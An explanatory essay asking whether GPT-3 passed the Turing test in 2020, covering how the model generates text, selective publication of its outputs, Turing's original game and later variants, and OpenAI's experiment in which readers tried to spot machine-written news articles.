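# Did GPT-3 Pass the Turing Test in 2020? Fooling Readers, Vague Prose and Indistinguishable Text

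## GPT-3 in 2020 and the argument that it passed

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues whatever text a person gives it. The artificial intelligence company OpenAI announced it in May 2020. Within months, GPT-3's output had appeared on a student's blog and in a Reddit account's posts, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced the model, had already reported an experiment in which people read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

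Commentators assessed GPT-3 with the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test's usual form, an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to identify the machine. Whether GPT-3 passed depends on what readers did in 2020 and on how much more the test requires.

### A model that continues text

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI barely changed the method and mostly built a bigger network and gave it more text. During training, the network processed hundreds of billions of words from web pages, books and Wikipedia. It predicted each token, a fragment averaging about 0.7 of a word, from the tokens before it, and the training process adjusted the parameters slightly whenever the prediction was off. GPT-3 could take account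 of at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or some 1,400 words.

The GPT-3 of mid-2020 had no other training, whereas the chat models that OpenAI released from late 2022 were trained further on conversations and on people's ratings of answers. Brown and colleagues left out fine-tuning, the usual extra training on examples of one task, because they wanted to see how far a user could steer the model with text alone.

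The text that a person supplies is the prompt, and the text that the model adds is the completion. One of the paper's examples uses invented words. A person wrote a definition of a "whatpu", a small furry animal, and a sentence using the word. After some more definitions and sentences in the same layout came a "Gigamuru", which the prompt defined as a type of Japanese musical instrument, and then the opening words of a request for an example sentence. GPT-3 continued: "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." It added that the speaker loves to play it at home. There is of course no uncle. The preceding text made a sentence of that shape likely, and a sentence about a gift is a likely thing for a person to write about an instrument. (The next word in the series, a verb "to screeg", came back in the past tense as "screeghed", with a stray h.)

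GPT-3 has only the prompt to work from, so a user has to write one that the wanted text would naturally follow. Brown and colleagues found that when they supplied only the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and continued with invented replies. A conversation also has to be set up in the prompt. The programmer Kevin Lacker got access that summer and questioned the model to see how human it would seem. Lacker explained in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) that the model only guesses what text comes next, so he had to start each session with a prepared list of questions and answers, beginning with one about life expectancy in the United States, which GPT-3 then extended.

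A person who "talked to" GPT-3 in 2020 was adding lines to a document that looked like a conversation, and the model's side of it had no fixed character. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, described this in Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), a set of short essays on a philosophy blog. Given the prompt "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", the model will write as Sarah and speak well of science. If the prompt introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, the model will write as Bob and dismiss science.

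### Why the same prompt gives different completions

GPT-3's network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000. Separate software then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A 200-word article takes nearly 300 such draws.

Take an invented case. The text so far is "The old man opened the", and the network gives 0.50 to "door", 0.30 to "box", 0.15 to "letter" and 0.05 to "sky". Two settings change the odds before the draw. The temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

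p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared and rescaled, so "door" rises to about 0.68 and "sky" falls below 0.01. As T approaches zero, the software picks the top token every time, and the same prompt gives practically the same completion. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches a threshold P and discards the rest. With P = 0.9 the software keeps "door", "box" and "letter", which total 0.95, and "sky" can't be picked.

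Each sampled word becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one different word near the start can lead to two quite different completions. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this by running the same prompt four times, with T = 1 and P = 0.9, asking for a poem called "Shadows on the Way" in the style of the American poet Wallace Stevens. One result opens "The sun was all we had", another "There is a way in the world", and a third describes a road that leads nowhere and mountains that turn the traveller's face to the north. All four sound vaguely like Stevens but share almost nothing except the title.

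### What the person who picks adds

Anyone with access could run a prompt ten times and publish the best completion. Dale (2020), in the *Natural Language Engineering* column *GPT-3: What's it good for?*, argued that many of the impressive examples in circulation had been cherry-picked in this way.

If a share p of a model's completions would pass as human writing to a reader, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n completions does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Dale cites an estimate by Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented heavily with both models, that it took about 100 tries with GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3 to get a piece of fiction worth showing off. If those figures are treated as success rates of 1% and 20%, five runs produce at least one presentable piece about 5% of the time with GPT-2 and about 67% of the time with GPT-3. With ten runs of GPT-3, the chance rises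 to 89%. GPT-3 is a large improvement, and Branwen's figure assumed a carefully worked prompt. But a reader who sees only the published piece cannot tell whether it came from a model that succeeds one time in five or nine times in ten.

Picking also takes the skill in question, because the person picking has to judge whether each draft would pass for human and discard those that would not. That person is therefore partly responsible for the success of the drafts that reach the public.

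The best-known case is an opinion piece that the *Guardian* ran in September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to the editors' note, GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and they had taken the best parts of each. Dale thought this "more than just a little disingenuous", and the *Guardian* had not published the eight originals at the time of Dale's column. Liam Porr, the student behind the blog, worked on a smaller scale. According to Neatorama's *When A Fake, AI-Generated Blog Becomes A Hit* (2020), Porr's script gave GPT-3 a headline and an introduction and got back several finished versions, so a person had to choose which one to publish.

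Some people were careful about selecting GPT-3's outputs. Askell labelled one sample as cherry-picked and another as the first completion, and said that the essay's ending was the second one the model generated. For their news-article experiment, Brown and colleagues had a program choose the outputs so that nobody could favour the good ones. They rightly call their four poems uncurated, but they had first "experimented with a few prompts". Choosing a prompt is also selection, though a much weaker kind than choosing among finished poems.

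### May to November 2020

Brown and colleagues published their paper on 28 May. On 11 June *OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2020) announced a private beta, in which approved applicants could send prompts to the model over the internet and receive completions. The company kept the model on its own computers, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it could cut off people who misused it. Early users posted many samples on social media in July, and Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) called the reaction of many of them "nothing short of ecstatic". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) also called the model "completely mindless" in its headline. Porr's blog made the news in mid-August, and the *Guardian* essay followed. On 22 September *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2020) announced the deal and reported that the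 company had received tens of thousands of applications for access. The story of the Reddit account broke in October. The New York Times published a long introduction for general readers, *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020), in late November.

The Turing test came up repeatedly in these months, usually as something GPT-3 was approaching. The subtitle of Vox's *GPT-3, explained* (2020) was "Computers are getting closer to passing the Turing Test". In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 seemed closer to passing than any earlier system, but added in brackets that "closer" does not mean "close". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to calm the excitement, saying "The GPT-3 hype is way too much".

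### The argument in three premises

The bolder claim, that GPT-3 had in effect passed already, rests on an argument whose steps different writers took separately. Put together, they are these:

1. Readers in 2020 took GPT-3's text for human.
2. Text that readers take for human cannot be told from human text.
3. A machine whose text cannot be told from human text passes the Turing test.

If all three premises are true, GPT-3 passed. The argument has a valid form, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning partway through.

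Much of the press simply reported that readers took the text for human. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) said that the people who voted Porr's post to the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, "thought it was real". TechTalks' sceptical *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) complained that reporters were treating the blog's 26,000 views in a week as proof that it had fooled people. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (2020) reported that the Reddit account had posted for more than a week before anyone noticed. OpenAI's raters knew that some of the articles might come from a machine, because their task was to say which, whereas visitors to Hacker News had no reason to wonder. "Took for human" therefore covers both people who considered the question and got it wrong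 and people who never thought to ask it.

Some coverage moved quickly, sometimes within a single paragraph, from saying that readers had been fooled to saying that the text "cannot be told apart" from human writing. The Loop's *College kid uses AI to create fake blog* (2020) quoted the report that few people had noticed Porr's experiment, then called machine-made content indistinguishable from the human kind, before adding: "At least if you don't look too hard." A briefing for businesses, *GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism* (2020), described the text as "at times indistinguishable from the work of a human author". Without such qualifications, the claim covers every judge, including patient ones, trained ones and software, and it holds only if looking harder would not have helped. A claim limited to a stated group of judges under stated conditions is much easier to establish,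 but it may be too weak to support the conclusion that GPT-3 passed the Turing test.

The last step, from indistinguishable text to a passed test, depends on how the test is defined. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's GPT-3 algorithm is here, and it's freakishly good at sounding human* (2020) described it as the problem of building a machine that can "convincingly pass itself off as a person", and judged that GPT-3 certainly advanced that goal. A single good article might count as a pass under that loose description. Turing's interrogator, though, can ask questions and choose the subject, and the hidden partner has to reply to whatever is asked. Under Turing's version, "text" in the third premise would have to include answers to unplanned questions, and it would matter whether a person was discarding the bad answers.

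The following sections test each premise in turn, starting with Turing's rules, because these determine how much the other two premises must establish.

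## What a Turing test requires

Under the third premise of the argument for GPT-3, a machine passes if nobody can tell its text from a person's. Turing, however, described a conversation in which someone who knows that a machine is taking part tries to work out which partner it is. He published one version in 1950 and described another on the radio in 1952. He left enough open that people still disagree about what counts as a pass, but both versions require the judge to do more than read something and give an opinion.

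### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit in a separate room from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and then has to say which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. They all type, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part.

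Most later writers drop the man and the woman, and have a machine play against a person while the interrogator tries to tell which is which. Copeland (2000) explained in *The Turing Test* that in this form the interrogator can ask questions as wide-ranging and penetrating as he or she likes. The computer may do anything to make the interrogator choose wrongly, including answering "No" to "Are you a computer?", and the person must help the interrogator.

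Turing gave some sample exchanges. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the player answers, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing remarks later in the paper that a well-programmed machine would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it. He also included a chess problem, and he thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

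In the paper's most quoted passage, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He did not say that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators, or that the game should last five minutes.

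The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing did not specify the test's duration, or even say that it must have one. He also did not specify the number of games, and scholars still dispute how to score them. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the three-party game with recent models, point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) that Turing also did not settle how much the players should know about one another or what incentives they should have.

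### The jury of 1952

In a BBC discussion broadcast in January 1952, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines (*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). Each juror questions one hidden player, either a machine or a person, and the jury judges "quite a number of times". The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

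Proudfoot reports that Turing worried jurors might call every player a machine, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong. This explains why some players are human, since a juror who knows that can't safely call them all machines. According to Proudfoot's account in IEEE Spectrum, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing answered "Anything" when someone asked what the judge could ask, and added that the questions need not really be questions, any more than questions in a law court are.

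He also predicted on the programme that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This fits the 1950 forecast if the two concern different standards. He thought that by 2000 a machine might mislead three average people in ten for five minutes, but that none would withstand unrestricted questioning until at least 2052.

### Questions on any subject

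Turing explained why the judge must be able to ask questions in his reply to Jefferson, who had argued that a machine could equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing imagined an interrogator questioning the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", and the author says nobody wants to be compared to that. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the author replies that a winter's day means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

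The sonnet alone cannot settle that. A machine that prints a stored poem by a human poet would satisfy a judge who only reads, but it would fail at the first question about a spring day. Storing answers to every possible question would not work either, since searching through them could take "thousands of millions of years", as Newman and Turing said on the radio.

Live questioning also prevents anyone from editing the machine's answers. The *Guardian* could take the best parts of eight GPT-3 essays, but in a live exchange the first reply counts. If a person chose among several replies, that person would be playing the game too. Jones and Bergen treat a prompt written beforehand as a form of programming, however, and Turing expected people to program the machine for the game.

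The interrogator must also be free to choose the subject, or the organisers can confine the conversation to whatever the machine does well. In 1948 Turing described a restricted game he had tried, in which someone plays chess against a program and a human and may find it "quite difficult to tell" which is which, although the program could only play chess. In 1991 the first contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversation programs, limited each program to one topic. The winner, PC Therapist, had the topic "whimsical conversation", in which a non sequitur is hardly a fault, and it fooled half the judges.

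Proudfoot thinks the interrogator's freedom has limits, because Turing's test is discursive and excludes the trick questions computer scientists usually ask to unmask chatbots, such as sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. That is hard to reconcile with Turing's "Anything", and an interrogator who avoided such questions would lose some of the best evidence.

### A human partner for comparison

The 1952 version, with one hidden player at a time, is now called the two-party test, and the 1950 version the three-party test. The result of a two-party test depends on how readily the judges say "human". If they call the machine human in 60% of conversations, that is not a pass if they call real people human 80% of the time. Trusting judges raise both rates and suspicious judges lower both, so the machine's rate means little without the human one. In a three-party test, the interrogator must pick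 exactly one of the two partners as human, so a general tendency to trust or suspect people cancels out.

According to Jones and Bergen, a machine that does well in the two-party test can easily be mistaken for a human, whereas one that wins half of its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human, at least to those interrogators in that setting. When they reported a two-party test in the earlier *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, they claimed a pass only "on some interpretations".

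The human partner must also try to come across as human, because a person who types like a robot for fun makes it easier for the machine to pass. In the online game "Human or Not?", which about 1.5 million people played, players could pretend to be chatbots to mislead each other.

### An interrogator who is looking, and has time

The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games knew that one partner was a person and the other an AI, as Jones stressed in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. People without that knowledge give no verdict that can be counted, so the silence of most of Porr's readers proves very little.

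Turing wanted average interrogators, but the judges' skill affects what a pass means. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why judges might fail to tell a machine from a human. The machine's answers may have the same statistical pattern as human ones, in which case no judge could do better than chance, or there may be a difference that the judges miss. To separate the two, they showed people pairs of short written answers to questions about a story, one by a human and one by a GPT model. When the model was GPT-5, people picked the human answer only slightly more often than chance. Yet the answers did differ in ways that most people could not use, since a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two sources with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was a much better judge than the people were.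 These judges only read the answers and could not ask anything, so the result does not show how well skilled questioners would do. It does show that ordinary judges' failure to tell two kinds of text apart is weak evidence that the texts are the same.

Time matters because each reply gives the interrogator more evidence. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator typically got about four replies from each partner. A machine can reduce that number by giving long answers that take up more of the game, a tactic that Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) call "stealing time" in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, and interrogators trying to identify the computer took about 14 minutes on average. Only four games ended within five minutes.

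A long game would have been especially hard for GPT-3, which could process only about 1,400 words at a time. A five-minute chat fits within that limit, but in a conversation of an hour or two the model would lose access to the opening, and the interrogator could test for this by asking about something said at the beginning.

A reading test and a post met online each lack several of these features:

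| Feature | Three-party Turing test | Reading test | Post met online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Interrogator questions both partners | None; the text is finished | Little or none |
| Human comparison | A person answers the same interrogator | Human texts, often shown separately | None |
| Judge knows a machine may be present | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Judge's aim | To find the machine | To label the text correctly | To read something interesting |
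| Length | Open; organisers often choose five minutes | One text | However long the reader stays |
| Choice of subject | Interrogator | Whoever writes the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Pass mark | Disputed; usually half the games | Accuracy near 50% | None; only views, votes and complaints |

### Passing means finding no difference

People have long disagreed about the standard in the last row. Some take the 70% from Turing's forecast as the pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. Others require that interrogators do no better than chance. Copeland, whose reading Temtsin and colleagues follow, returns to Turing's original question and compares how often interrogators are right about the machine with how often they are right in the game between a man and a woman. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the game between a man and a woman, interrogators were right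 in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not reliably different from guessing. On that small sample, the second and third standards are about the same, and a machine that fools 30% of interrogators meets neither.

A pass at 50% means that the experiment found no reliable difference between the machine and a human, but a weak experiment can miss a real difference. Suppose that interrogators can pick out the human 60% of the time. In an experiment with 20 games, the usual statistical test requires at least 15 right answers to conclude that they beat chance, and they would reach 15 only about 13% of the time. The other 87% of such experiments would find no significant difference, which an incautious experimenter could call a pass. With 400 games, the same interrogators would beat chance by a significant margin about 99% of the time.

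More games do not help if the interrogators aren't trying. Let g be the share of verdicts that are coin-flips and a the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then

g/2 + (1 − g)a

If 90% of verdicts are random guesses and the others are right 80% of the time, overall accuracy is 53%, and the machine seems to have almost passed. Experimenters can check for this problem by including a machine so weak that any attentive interrogator should catch it. If the interrogators can't tell even this machine from a person, the experiment could not have detected much, and the stronger machine's success is not evidence of its ability.

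Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for this check. In their five-minute games, interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, so they were right 77% of the time. By the formula, at most 46% of those verdicts were coin-flips, even if all the other interrogators were always right. If 46% were coin-flips and the attentive interrogators could spot a stronger machine 70% of the time, overall accuracy would still be about 61%, which an experiment with a few hundred games would detect. The check rules out a useless experiment, but it doesn't establish that the interrogators were good, because people who notice a crude program may still miss a subtle one.

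A machine that wins far more than half its games, as one of Jones and Bergen's did, is strictly speaking distinguishable, because interrogators could identify it by reversing their verdicts. Jones and Bergen still count this as a pass, since real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and a very convincing person would beat most others at the same game. This seems reasonable if the test is about deceiving an interrogator, but less reasonable if it requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a person.

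### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA and described it in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. The program looks for keywords and rearranges the user's sentence according to fixed rules, so that "I am worried about my brother" might produce "How long have you been worried about your brother?" A therapist is one of the few people who can keep answering this way without seeming odd. Some users thought the program understood them, and critics of Turing have cited it ever since as proof that his test is too easy.

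The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the standard requirement, which is that a program must repeatedly fool a questioner who knows that one of the two partners is a machine. Fooling ordinary observers in other circumstances is not enough. ELIZA's early users were not looking for a machine or comparing ELIZA with a person. When Jones and Bergen's interrogators did both, most of them identified ELIZA as the machine.

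Still, 23% is a lot for a program of that kind. Some of those verdicts were probably careless, but Jones and Bergen found that many interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. By 2026 people had a firm idea of how a chatbot talks, and ELIZA did not fit it. One judge's mistake may therefore reflect that judge's idea of machines more than the machine itself, which is another reason to compare overall rates rather than collect anecdotes.

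Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London in 2014, and the organisers announced that it had passed. Some writers accepted this, and BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* describes the event as the occasion "when a machine first passed the Turing test". Temtsin and colleagues argue that the organisers mistook Turing's forecast for a pass mark. Goostman's 33% falls clearly short of the 50% standard.

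Even as a test of the forecast, the trial was weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it was too small to support a conclusion about the average interrogator. A program that fools 20% of judges on average would still fool ten or more in a panel of 30 about 6% of the time, so organisers who hold enough events will eventually get that result by chance.

Goostman's character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, excused bad grammar, ignorance and changes of subject, and many people thought this was cheating. Turing would probably have allowed it. He said on the radio that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", and Proudfoot takes this to include posing as a foreigner. The fair response to Goostman is to give the interrogator more time, and perhaps to use a real Ukrainian 13-year-old as the other partner.

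### The writer's Turing test

Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun proposed a looser standard for GPT-3 in *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?* (2020). They admitted that the model sometimes failed at the simplest linguistic tasks, but said it could also excel at harder ones, such as imitating an author or "waxing philosophical". Earlier programs had produced jumbled poems or chatted within narrow topics. A literary scholar would naturally ask whether GPT-3 can write as a writer does.

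There are good reasons to judge it this way. Readers never get to question most authors, and nobody thinks less of a novel because its author is dead. Many good writers would do badly if questioned about their own prose. If the worry is about fake reviews or student essays, the finished text is what matters, because nobody will question the writer. This looser use of "Turing test" is also well established. Proudfoot's encyclopedia entry mentions "Turing-style" tests of virtual characters and fake social media accounts, each of which keeps only part of Turing's format.

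Passing a writer's test would show only that a text meets a reader's expectations of human writing. The text could have come from a copying machine, or from a process in which a person wrote the prompt and threw away four drafts out of five. GPT-3 was certainly more than a copying machine, and imitating an author in new sentences is a real achievement. But a reader who finds the result convincing cannot tell these cases apart, whereas Turing's interrogator can question the writer, for example by asking whether "a spring day" would do as well in the first line of a sonnet. The 52% accuracy of OpenAI's raters is likewise evidence about short articles and the people who read them.

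The label "Turing test" is harmless if a writer says which test it refers to, but it misleads when a machine passes the loose test and the writer concludes that it could pass as human under questioning, which is what Turing's test checks.

### Tests stricter than Turing's

Others have found Turing's game, or at least the five-minute version, too easy. The best-known alternative dates from 2002, when Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice, and they agreed on detailed rules.

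Three judges each interview one computer and three humans, spending two hours with each. Two hours is as long as 24 of the usual five-minute games. The computer must persuade at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

This rules out most of the easy ways to pass. In two hours, judges can return to earlier answers, and the ranking prevents a computer from passing just because the judges were generous to everyone. The weakness is the small panel. A computer that fools any given judge 30% of the time, the rate Turing forecast, would fool at least two judges out of three in about 22% of attempts. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but a single trial with three judges can't establish much about how often a computer fools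 judges. Long interviews with many judges would be better, but they are expensive.

Jones and Bergen suggest other ways to make the test harder, including expert interrogators, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Such a test would show whether anyone can tell the machine from a human, which is more useful to know for security than whether an average person can. But Turing asked for average interrogators and excluded experts on machines, so a machine that failed the harder test might still pass his.

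A further proposal, the "Total Turing Test", requires a robot with human perceptual and motor skills as well as conversation. A similar requirement seems to underlie the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's verdict that GPT-3 was "not close to passing the Turing Test", since the first reason it gives is that GPT-3 "neither perceives nor acts". Turing put the players in another room to keep perception and movement out of the test, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it up in artificial flesh. If GPT-3 fell short of his test in 2020, the reason must be what it typed when people questioned it.

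## OpenAI's news-article experiment

The best evidence that people could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's is OpenAI's experiment with short news articles, in which raters were right 52% of the time. That result supports the second premise of the argument that GPT-3 passed, but how strongly depends on what the raters saw and what the organisers let them do.

### The quiz

Brown and colleagues arbitrarily picked 25 articles published in early 2020 on Newser, a website that summarizes other outlets' stories. The articles averaged about 215 words, and none were in the models' training data. For each one, they kept the title and subtitle and had a model write a new article under them.

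OpenAI prompted GPT-3 with three earlier news articles, followed by the title and subtitle of the new article. The earlier articles showed the genre but contained nothing about the event GPT-3 was to describe.

Each model wrote five articles per title, and a program chose the one closest in length to the human article, so raters could not judge by length. The rule probably wasn't perfectly neutral, because it would tend to discard articles that broke off early or rambled on.

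Brown and colleagues tested eight models of different sizes, each with a separate group of about 80 people in the United States. They recruited the raters through Positly, a service that lists reliable workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid each rater $12 for a task they expected, based on pilot runs, to take an hour.

Each model's quiz had two versions. Both included all 25 titles, and humans had written about half of the articles in each. If a title appeared with the human article in one version, it appeared with the machine's article in the other, so no rater saw both. Raters gave each article one of five answers: very likely human, more likely human, "I don't know", more likely machine, or very likely machine. Detection accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", with "more likely" and "very likely" answers counted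 equally.

The organisers told raters not to look up the articles or their content, asked at the end whether they had, and excluded those who said yes. That removed 9 of the 80 people in the GPT-3 group. Some of the remaining 71 may have looked things up and denied it, but this would have raised their accuracy, so it can't explain a score near 50%.

A ninth group rated articles from a deliberately bad control model. It had 160 million parameters, no prompt, and extra randomness in its choice of words. The control had the same purpose as ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's games.

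### Accuracy by size of model

| Parameters | Detection accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (160 million, deliberately bad) | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
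| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

Raters judged the control articles correctly 86% of the time, so at most 28% of those verdicts were random guesses, even if all the others were right. No one could take part twice, so these raters came from the same pool of workers as the 71 people who rated GPT-3 but were not the same people. If 28% of the GPT-3 verdicts were also random guesses, the rest would have been right about 53% of the time, still close to chance. Raters also spent more time per article as the models got larger, which suggests they had not stopped trying.

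Raters' accuracy generally falls as the models grow, but they found the 760-million-parameter model easier to spot than the one half its size. Each model supplied only 25 articles, so a few unusually good or bad ones could probably move its score by several points. The intervals in the table do not account for this, because Brown and colleagues calculated them from the variation among raters, not articles. Their significance tests also compare each model only with the control. The tiny p-value for GPT-3 (about 10⁻³⁴) therefore means that its articles were much harder to spot than the control's poor articles, an unsurprising result.

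### What 52% amounts to

Seventy-one raters with 25 articles each could give 1,775 verdicts, or about 1,640 after excluding the 7.8% of answers that were "I don't know". About 850 of these (52%) were right, roughly 30 more than the 820 expected from guessing. That is less than half an extra correct answer per rater. The same calculation for the control group gives a surplus of about 600.

These figures are approximate because Brown and colleagues averaged the accuracy of individual raters instead of pooling the verdicts, and because a score that rounds to 52% could mean a surplus of anywhere from about 25 to about 40. The interval of 49% to 54% includes 50%, so the raters may have had only a slight ability to spot GPT-3, or none.

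The single figure also says little about which mistakes people made. Let H be the share of human articles that raters called human, and M the share of GPT-3's articles that they called human. With about half the articles of each kind,

accuracy = (H + 1 − M) / 2

An accuracy of 52% means that H, the share of human articles that raters called human, was 4 percentage points higher than M, the share of GPT-3's articles that they called human. Trusting raters would produce this result if they called 80% of the human articles and 76% of GPT-3's articles human, as would suspicious raters with 50% and 46%. Brown and colleagues did not publish H and M for the whole quiz, so their result does not show that GPT-3 "fooled 48% of readers". It might have fooled three quarters of them, if they also called about 79% of the Newser articles human.

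### Articles of 500 words

Articles of 200 words are short, and earlier research had found that people get better at spotting machine text the longer the passage is. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, which they called preliminary, with 12 world-news articles that Reuters had published in late 2019 and that averaged 569 words. They gave GPT-3 each article's title and location, plus one other Reuters article as a sample, and its versions averaged 498 words.

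OpenAI also tried to make people read more carefully by revealing each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and asking comprehension questions. It excluded 19 of the 81 raters for failing a check on whether they had looked things up, which left 62. Their accuracy was 88% on articles from a control model and, as before, 52% on articles from GPT-3.

More than twice as much text, and slower reading, apparently did not help raters tell GPT-3's articles from human ones. This counts in GPT-3's favour, since the obvious objection to the main experiment was that the articles were too short. But the evidence is thinner than in the main experiment. The 62 raters gave about 665 verdicts on 12 titles, and the interval for their accuracy runs from 48% to 57%, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement with length. The result also does not extend to much longer texts. In the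 same paper, Brown and colleagues list among GPT-3's weaknesses that it starts to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages and sometimes contradicts itself.

### The article that fooled nearly everyone

Brown and colleagues printed the GPT-3 article that raters found hardest to identify. Its title was "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split" and its subtitle was "Those who oppose gay marriage will form their own denomination". Only 12% of raters' judgments of it were correct. About half of the 71 raters would have seen this version, so perhaps four people identified it as machine-written. That score is too low to be the result of guessing, so most raters evidently thought a person had written the article.

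UM News' *Diverse leaders' group offers separation plan* reported that 16 bishops and other leaders published a proposal on 3 January 2020 for dividing the United Methodist Church. They had negotiated it in private with the help of a mediator, Kenneth Feinberg. Under the plan, congregations that wanted to keep the restrictions on same-sex marriage and gay clergy could leave, form a new denomination and take $25 million with them. The General Conference, the church's legislature, still had to approve the plan in May. The human-written article, Newser's *United Methodists Agree to Historic Split* (2020), covers these points in two paragraphs, though its title somewhat overstates how much the Methodists had agreed to.

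GPT-3 had only the title and subtitle. In its article, the church agreed to split "after two days of intense debate", but no such debate had taken place. The article then describes a vote at the church's "annual General Conference in May" to strengthen the ban on gay clergy. According to MPR News' *Methodist leaders propose plan for amicable separation* (2020), a similar vote took place at a special meeting in St. Louis in February 2019, where the stricter rules won by 438 votes to 384.

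GPT-3's worst mistake was to write that opponents of the stricter rules planned to form a separate denomination, when in reality the supporters were going to leave. A rater could notice a problem without the internet, because according to the subtitle the opponents of gay marriage are the ones leaving, and GPT-3's own first sentence describes the new denomination as "theologically and socially conservative".

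GPT-3 also called the coming split the church's second, after one in 1968 in which about 10% of members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The year and the name are right, but the 1968 event was a merger. According to United Methodist Communications' *When was The United Methodist Church created?*, the Evangelical United Brethren and the Methodist Church merged that April to create the United Methodist Church. GPT-3 also described the United Methodists as the country's largest Protestant denomination in the early 20th century, decades before the denomination existed.

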